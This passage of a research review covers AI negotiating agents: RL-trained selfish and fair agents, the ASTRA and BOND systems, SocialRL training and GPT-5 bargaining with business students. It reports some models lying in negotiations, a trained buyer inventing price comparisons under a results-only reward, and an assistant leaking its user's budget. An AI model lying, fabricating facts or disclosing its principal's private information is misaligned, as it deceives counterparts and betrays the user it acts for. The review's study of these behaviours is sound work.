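The case for value creation is stronger in completed deals alone, where the "wisely" selfish agent and its partners averaged 13.39 joint points, compared with 12.01 to 12.67 for the fair agents and theirs. But this comparison excludes about a tenth of the selfish agent's conversations and only a twentieth of the fair agents', and the excluded conversations may well have been the difficult ones.

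Chawla and colleagues illustrate the agent's skill with a negotiation in which it got a good deal, but not the best one available. The person cared only about the single book, worth 10 points to them, while the agent valued the ball at 5, the book at 2 and each of three hats at 1. The agent first asked for the ball and the book, which would have left the person with no points. After the person objected, it proposed taking the ball and two hats, and they settled on 7 points for the agent and 10 for the person. The third hat went to the person, who had no use for it, so the agent could have had 8 points without reducing the person's score.

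The drop in walkaways is the firmer finding. People walked away from the "wisely" selfish agent in 10 of 103 conversations, compared with 19 of 96 for the standard selfish agent and 22 of 90 for the selfish agent that had practised on a fair one. The three rates differ by a statistically significant amount, which fits the explanation that an agent learns to concede when its practice partner can refuse. Walkaway rates for the fair agents were low and did not differ significantly by practice partner.

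Two features of the study weaken even this result a little. Each training recipe produced only one agent, so some of the difference between recipes could be luck in a single training run. And in nearly 30 percent of cases, the deal the person entered did not match the one the agent entered. Under the original rules, both would have scored zero. Chawla and colleagues instead read these conversations to determine what the parties had agreed, and discarded the few that were unclear. That was sensible for a study of bargaining, since most of the mismatches were simple errors, but it made the published scores higher than the agents would have earned under the original rules.

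### Why people still preferred the fair agents

People were more satisfied after negotiating with fair agents than with selfish ones, and they liked the fair agents more. Both differences were highly significant. The "wisely" selfish agent was rated highest of the three selfish agents but lower than every fair agent on both measures.

Chawla and colleagues attribute the extra satisfaction to the extra points that people earned with fair agents. This cannot be the full explanation, because people who faced the "wisely" selfish agent earned the most points. The way it bargained may have annoyed them. Its conversations were longer, averaging 6.3 utterances compared with 4.4 to 4.9 for the fair agents, and it used more words in each message. Whether participants were prosocial or proself, as measured by a personality test, seems not to have mattered much, since the agents' performance did not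 differ significantly between the two groups.

Chawla and colleagues give these ratings less weight because each person met the agent only once. That is reasonable for a one-off game, but an agent that deals with the same supplier every month would have good reason to accept the fair agents' slightly lower joint score, if it is lower at all, to be better liked.

### Selfish agents among themselves

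The researchers also ran 388 negotiations for every pairing of the six agents. Two copies of the standard selfish agent averaged only 1.07 points each because they almost never agreed. Against the fair agent trained on the imitation model, the same selfish agent scored 8.67 points to the fair agent's 4.72.

The "wisely" selfish agent was much steadier. It averaged 5.88 points against its own copy and never fell below 5.49 against any of the six opponents, while all three fair agents dropped to about 4.7 against the two more stubborn selfish agents. An owner who expects exploitative opponents would have a reason to choose it. But with all six opponents counted equally, it and the fair agent that had practised on a fair partner both averaged 6.2 points. Two copies of the "wisely" selfish agent also produced fewer joint points (11.6) than two copies of any fair agent (12.5 to 13.1).

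That last comparison fits poorly with the larger lesson Chawla and colleagues draw. They liken their result to Adam Smith's "invisible hand", the idea that people pursuing their own interests can end up benefiting others. If self-interest on both sides were enough to benefit both, two selfish agents should do at least as well together as two fair ones.

The paper also opens with a quotation that it wrongly credits to Smith, which says that an invisible hand guides profit-seeking firms towards the good of the whole world. The economist Joseph Stiglitz said this when summarising how people often cite Smith, and he went on to say that free markets by themselves often do not lead to what is best. The blog post *Why George Stiglitz is often almost right and as often quite wrong* (2006), which gets Stiglitz's first name wrong, reproduces his full answer.

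Scholars disagree about how much Smith meant by "invisible hand". Chawla and colleagues cite William Grampp for their reading, and he tied the phrase's use in *The Wealth of Nations* to merchants who invest at home. *Adam Smith's Invisible Hands*, a reply to Grampp, defends a much wider meaning. The experiment does not fit either reading well. With the same selfish reward, joint points ranged from 9.79 to 12.09 depending on the practice partner. A partner that could refuse a deal helped, together with a rule that penalized both sides for a refusal, and the researchers had to supply both.

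### Small networks and short conversations

Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their test was limited. Their agents were small recurrent networks, an older design that processes text one word at a time, chosen because it took little enough computing power to train several versions. DealOrNoDeal fixes the items and each side's priorities in advance, whereas people in real negotiations may change their minds about what they want. All the participants were Americans, and bargaining habits differ between cultures.

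They also suspected that training with many different partners would work best, because the agent could learn when to push and when to give way. They tried this, but training became unstable whenever the partner changed. They thought the conversations may have been too short for the agent to work out what sort of partner it had, and they recommended longer tasks such as CaSiNo.

Larger models have since made self-play easier. Liao and colleagues had two copies of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, play 500 rounds of DealOrNoDeal. They kept the conversations with above-average scores, trained the model to imitate those, and repeated the process up to ten times. The model's language stayed coherent, although both copies changed during training. When they rewarded it only for its own points, its average score with people rose from 0.8 to 4.9.

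Nearly all of that gain came from reaching more agreements, which rose from 13 to 77 percent of games with people. In the games with people that ended in a deal, scores did not improve. GPT-3.5 had initially broken the rules and invented items, which was a different problem from the standard selfish agent's. But neither experiment produced an agent that got more for itself from each deal with a person. The "wisely" selfish agent earned a little less per deal than the standard one (6.54 points against 6.96) and made up for it by closing more deals.

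General-purpose language models can have the opposite fault to the standard selfish agent. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) found that they tend to make generous offers to win acceptance, which leaves them open to exploitation. Reinforcement learning can now correct this in much larger models. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a mid-sized model rewarded for its economic results gained more than twice as much as far larger models, including a version of GPT-5.4, and held up against stronger and more hostile opponents than it had met in training.

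## How well do large language models negotiate, and what has this work contributed?

In *Are LLMs Effective Negotiators?*, Gratch's group (Kwon, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) tested six language models on the separate skills a negotiator needs. They built 35 tasks from four collections of human negotiations, including CaSiNo and DealOrNoDeal. In each task, a model had to answer a question about the rules or the final deal, label an utterance, infer the partner's priorities or write the next message.

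GPT-4, the strongest of the six models, inferred partners' priorities well, and its accuracy improved as it saw more of the conversation. Most of the smaller open models did little better than always giving the most common answer. But GPT-4 correctly answered only 81 percent of the questions about facts stated in its own instructions, though a simple rule-based program could have answered them all. It also got worse at recalling its own priorities as the conversation went on.

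It was much weaker at estimating how satisfied people were with their deals, and its estimates had a correlation of only about 0.3 with their own ratings. Experts rated its CaSiNo messages almost as strategic as the human originals (3.24 against 3.38 out of 5), but its DealOrNoDeal messages were significantly worse than people's. The models in general also tended to accept unfair offers, which Kwon and colleagues found hard to correct by changing the instructions.

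These models are now several generations old. Even in 2024, GPT-4 calculated points almost perfectly when asked to reason step by step. The tendency to give in has lasted longer, and researchers have focused much of their later work on removing it.

### ASTRA: leaving the sums to a solver

*ASTRA* (Kwon, Hae and colleagues, including Gratch and Lucas, 2025) describes an agent for the campsite task that needs no training. The agent runs on GPT-4o and uses a separate program to calculate offers. Early in the conversation, it asks about the partner's priorities. If the answer is unclear, it assumes the partner's priorities are the opposite of its own, and it revises this guess when the partner's words or offers contradict it.

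The agent then prepares each offer in three steps:

1. It compares the partner's last two offers. A partner who now asks for more points counts as greedy, one who asks for fewer as generous, and one who asks for the same as neutral. It also judges whether the latest offer is fair, mainly by the gap between the two scores.
2. It generates possible offers with a linear program, a standard method for maximising a formula within set limits. The formula is S_a + (1 − λ) S_p, where S_a is the agent's score and S_p is its estimate of the partner's. The language model chooses λ, between 0 and 1, and a cap that S_a may not exceed. The program also tries nearby values of both.
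3. It rates each possible offer on how likely the partner is to accept it and on how well it fits one of nine bargaining tactics, such as opening high or trading one item for another. The best-rated offer goes into the message.

A higher λ makes the agent more selfish. On average, it chose a λ of about 0.9 against greedy partners, 0.5 against neutral ones and 0.3 against generous ones. This is a form of tit-for-tat, in which a negotiator responds in kind to a partner's concessions or stubbornness.

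To illustrate the formula, suppose ASTRA played P1 in the sample CaSiNo conversation. P1 values water at 5, food at 4 and firewood at 3, while P2 values food at 5, firewood at 4 and water at 3. With λ at 0, ASTRA would count both scores equally and keep only the water, for 15 points to P2's 27. With λ at 0.5 and a cap of 25, it would ask for all the water, one food and two firewood, for 25 points to P2's 14. With the cap lowered to 22, it would give up one package of firewood, for 22 points to P2's 18.

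Most of the agent's concessions therefore come from the cap. Each package is worth at least 3 points to the agent and at most 5 to the partner, so the formula favours keeping as much as the cap allows whenever λ is above 0.4.

### Better for whom?

Kwon and colleagues ran 100 simulated negotiations for each pairing. They compared ASTRA with a version without the three-step module, and with a selfish agent trained on CaSiNo using an updated version of the group's 2023 method. In the table, a walkaway counts as 5 points for each side.

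| Agent | Partner | Agent's points, agreed deals only | Walkaways | Agent's points, all | Partner's points, all | Joint points, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASTRA | Ordinary | 24.31 | 16% | 21.22 | 12.98 | 34.2 |
| Without the module | Ordinary | 20.75 | 4% | 20.12 | 16.36 | 36.5 |
| Selfish, 2023 style | Ordinary | 18.86 | 0% | 18.86 | 19.06 | 37.9 |
| ASTRA | Told to be fair | 25.24 | 35% | 18.16 | 10.80 | 29.0 |
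| ASTRA | Told to be greedy | 24.33 | 85% | 7.90 | 6.68 | 14.6 |

In agreed deals, the module raised the agent's score by about 3.6 points. The joint score was also slightly higher (38.8 points against 37.6), so the solver seems to find better trades. When walkaways are included, the agent's gain shrinks to 1.1 points and its partner loses 3.4. By that measure, ASTRA earns the most for its own side of the three agents but has the lowest joint score.

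Against the greedy partner, it was a poor choice even for its owner, averaging 7.9 points when half the supplies would be worth 18. Kwon and colleagues describe the walkaways as strategic and mention reputation and future negotiations. But each simulation was a single negotiation, and one of the agent's rules makes it leave whenever the partner has refused to concede for three turns, even if the current offer is worth more than the 5 points it gets for leaving.

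Six experts rated ASTRA's messages as more strategic than its partner's (2.91 versus 1.98 on a four-point scale). No human negotiated with ASTRA, so the study cannot show whether people would like it or negotiate with it again. The group had asked researchers to measure both in its survey.

### Knowing what the other side wants

ASTRA's calculations depend on its guess about the partner's priorities. CaSiNo is convenient for testing such guesses because its three items can be ranked in only six ways. The opponent model that Chawla, Lucas, May and Gratch published in 2022 predicted the exact order 48.7 percent of the time, compared with about 17 percent for random guessing. That score averages the model's accuracy after one to five of the opponent's utterances, with the most weight on the earliest predictions.

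Cui and Lin (2026), in *Distilling Bayesian Belief States into Language Models for Auditable Negotiation*, trained a version of Meta's Llama model on the same task and reached 53.8 percent. Their model has 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), about 64 times as many as the 2022 model. A 70-billion-parameter Llama without this training scored only 37.3 percent, on a smaller test set. The five-point gain over the 2022 model is small given the difference in size, and a few opening messages may not reveal much more.

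Cui and Lin's main system, BOND, which is separate from the model that scored 53.8, gives a probability for each of the six orders, so a person can inspect the agent's estimates at every turn. It has two versions, a "teacher" and a "student". In the teacher, a language model rates how well the conversation fits each order, and the system turns the ratings into probabilities. A planner then checks every possible split and picks the one with the highest sum of the agent's points and the partner's expected points. The student is a single language model trained to imitate the teacher's output, first the probabilities and then the action and the message.

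They measured the probabilities with the Brier score, which averages the squared difference between each probability and the true value, 1 for the correct order and 0 for the other five. Lower scores are better, and giving all six orders equal probability scores 0.139. The teacher scored 0.085 and the student 0.114. The 70-billion-parameter Llama scored 0.194, so its confident guesses were worse than equal probabilities. The student was also overconfident. Its average confidence was 72.5 percent, but the order it rated most likely was correct on only 51.8 percent of turns.

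Cui and Lin then tested whether the student's beliefs governed its actions. Before it chose an action, they replaced its probabilities with complete certainty in a badly wrong order. This changed its action or offer on only 1.8 percent of turns, or about 19 turns. That percentage slightly understates the link, because most turns involved no decision. But even if all the changes fell on the 181 turns that the researchers counted as involving one, about nine in ten decisions stayed the same.

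The student's training explains this. The teacher's planner takes the probabilities as input, so a different belief can lead to a different choice. The student only had to reproduce the teacher's text, so it could learn to predict the action directly from the conversation. A version trained without the probabilities was slightly better at predicting when people would accept. The student's stated beliefs are therefore useful as a separate estimate of what the partner wants, but a poor explanation of the student's own actions.

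Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) found a related problem in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*. They had language models, mainly Alibaba's Qwen3, negotiate ten terms of a car sale, and sometimes gave one side a ranked list of the other's preferences. Agents with the list identified those preferences early and accurately in their written reasoning. Unlike BOND's student, they also seem to have acted on them, but often by giving the other side what it wanted without getting much in return. When only the seller had the list, the buyer's score rose from 0.650 to 0.719 (1 is the ideal deal) and the seller's fell from 0.446 to 0.402.

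Cosentino and colleagues also had each agent write down what it would give and ask for before every offer. This did not make the deals more efficient, and among informed agents the share of negotiations that ended without a deal rose from 13 to 20 percent. ASTRA and BOND's teacher avoid part of this problem by passing their estimates to a program that calculates the trade. But ASTRA's walkaways show that a good offer can still fail if the agent misjudges how the partner will respond.

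### Training a small model to hold out

Researchers outside the group now both train and test negotiators on CaSiNo. Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, used it as one of six tasks in SocialRL, a Microsoft Research project on agents that act for a user. The other five were DealOrNoDeal, haggling over second-hand goods, agreeing job terms, scheduling a meeting and buying in an online marketplace. Hua and colleagues argue that the training that makes an assistant open and agreeable also makes it a poor representative, because the assistant reveals its user's private information and gives in at the first resistance.

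They started with a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. Before training, 62 percent of its opening messages in the marketplace task revealed the buyer's maximum price or budget. In one CaSiNo negotiation, it reduced its demand from all three packages of food to one immediately after a single refusal.

Hua and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning, with a reward based only on the agent's own result. For CaSiNo, they converted that result to a score from 0 to 1, which rises most steeply around the best result the agent could get from an efficient split in which neither side would prefer the other's share. They first trained a specialist model for each task, then a single model on all six tasks in turn.

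| Model | CaSiNo | Average of six tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B before training | 0.476 | 0.389 |
| Specialist for each task | 0.503 | 0.619 |
| Single model trained on all six | 0.482 | 0.627 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.488 | 0.613 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.559 | 0.708 |

Matching GPT-5.2 on average is impressive for such a small model, but three quarters of the single model's improvement came from the marketplace and scheduling tasks. It gained only 0.006 on CaSiNo, less than the variation between repeated tests. GPT-5.5 was well ahead both on CaSiNo and on average, and OpenAI has since released newer models.

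The CaSiNo specialist's behaviour changed more than its score. The share of games in which it conceded too much fell from 17.3 to 13.6 percent, and it began to set limits such as "I require at least 2 food packages." Courteous language rose from 16 to 59 percent of its messages, and firm language such as "final offer" rose from 1 to 11 percent. Training by imitation alone instead raised the share of games with too many concessions to 29.4 percent, which supports the argument in the group's 2022 survey that imitation is not enough.

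Hua and colleagues also suggest a possible reason why knowing the other side's priorities helps so little. Among their trained models, those that better predicted the partner's next action tended to get better results, while accuracy about the partner's preferences had little relation to results. This is a correlation, but it fits the car-sale experiment, in which agents knew what the other side wanted and still bargained badly.

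Rewarding only results also has a drawback. In the second-hand goods task, the trained buyer cited prices of comparable products although it had no information about any. Hua and colleagues count these invented comparisons as a limitation. Such inventions are to be expected when the reward depends on the price and not on honesty.

### Against trained people

Most of these results come from programs negotiating with other programs. In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 negotiate with students from a business school's negotiation courses. They measured how the two sides divided the surplus, the value a deal creates beyond what both would have had without one.

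When GPT-5 and students bargained over the price of a property, GPT-5 took 60.3 percent of the surplus and the students took 39.7 percent. The students were always the sellers, so their role could explain some of the gap. In a job negotiation with several issues, the researchers assigned roles at random and gave GPT-5 extra prompts to track the conversation and plan ahead. GPT-5 took 46.2 percent, and the students, who had just been coached on this kind of bargaining, took 53.8 percent. The difference was not statistically significant, but with only 40 negotiations in the analysis, the test could easily have missed a modest human advantage.

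In another job negotiation, two copies of GPT-5 bargaining with each other achieved 96 percent of the greatest possible surplus, compared with 87 percent for 23 pairs of students. A general-purpose model can thus already negotiate at about the level of a trained student, which is much higher than that of the untrained beginner Gratch's group had in mind when it set out to build practice partners.

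Zhu and colleagues also used language models to judge how honest each agent was and what reputation its behaviour would earn. In negotiations between models, Gemini 3 Pro lied in about 40 percent of cases and Grok 4 in about 11 percent. Agents that lied more than their opponents tended to get a larger share of the surplus, and agents with better reputations than their opponents tended to get a smaller share. Both effects were small, about two percentage points for a typical difference between agents.

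By contrast, warmer agents did better in the MIT competition described in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, although dominant agents were especially good at claiming value for themselves. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because an agent's share of the surplus measures only how much it claims, not how many deals it closes or whether the other side is satisfied. An agent can also be both warm and firm, as the trained CaSiNo specialist was.

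### From dividing goods to settling disputes

Gratch and his colleagues have moved towards studying angrier conflicts, such as the jersey dispute in KODIS, where talks fail far more often than in campsite negotiations. The buyer and seller argue over a refund, the negative reviews they have posted about each other and who should apologise. Participants in CaSiNo received random priorities, but those in KODIS set their own by dividing 100 points among the issues.

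Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, used the same dispute to test whether a language model could calm the parties. They recruited 164 people as sellers and had GPT-4o play the buyer. Each dispute had an AI mediator, a human mediator or none. For the AI mediator, a smaller GPT-5 model determined when to step in and the full model wrote the message. The AI mediators reduced negative emotion significantly more than the human ones and suggested more trade-offs. They may also have helped more when the parties had more to gain from trading, but that result was only marginally significant. The human mediators, however, were online workers without professional training. Both kinds of mediator could also see each side's priorities, which a mediator in a real dispute would first have to find out.
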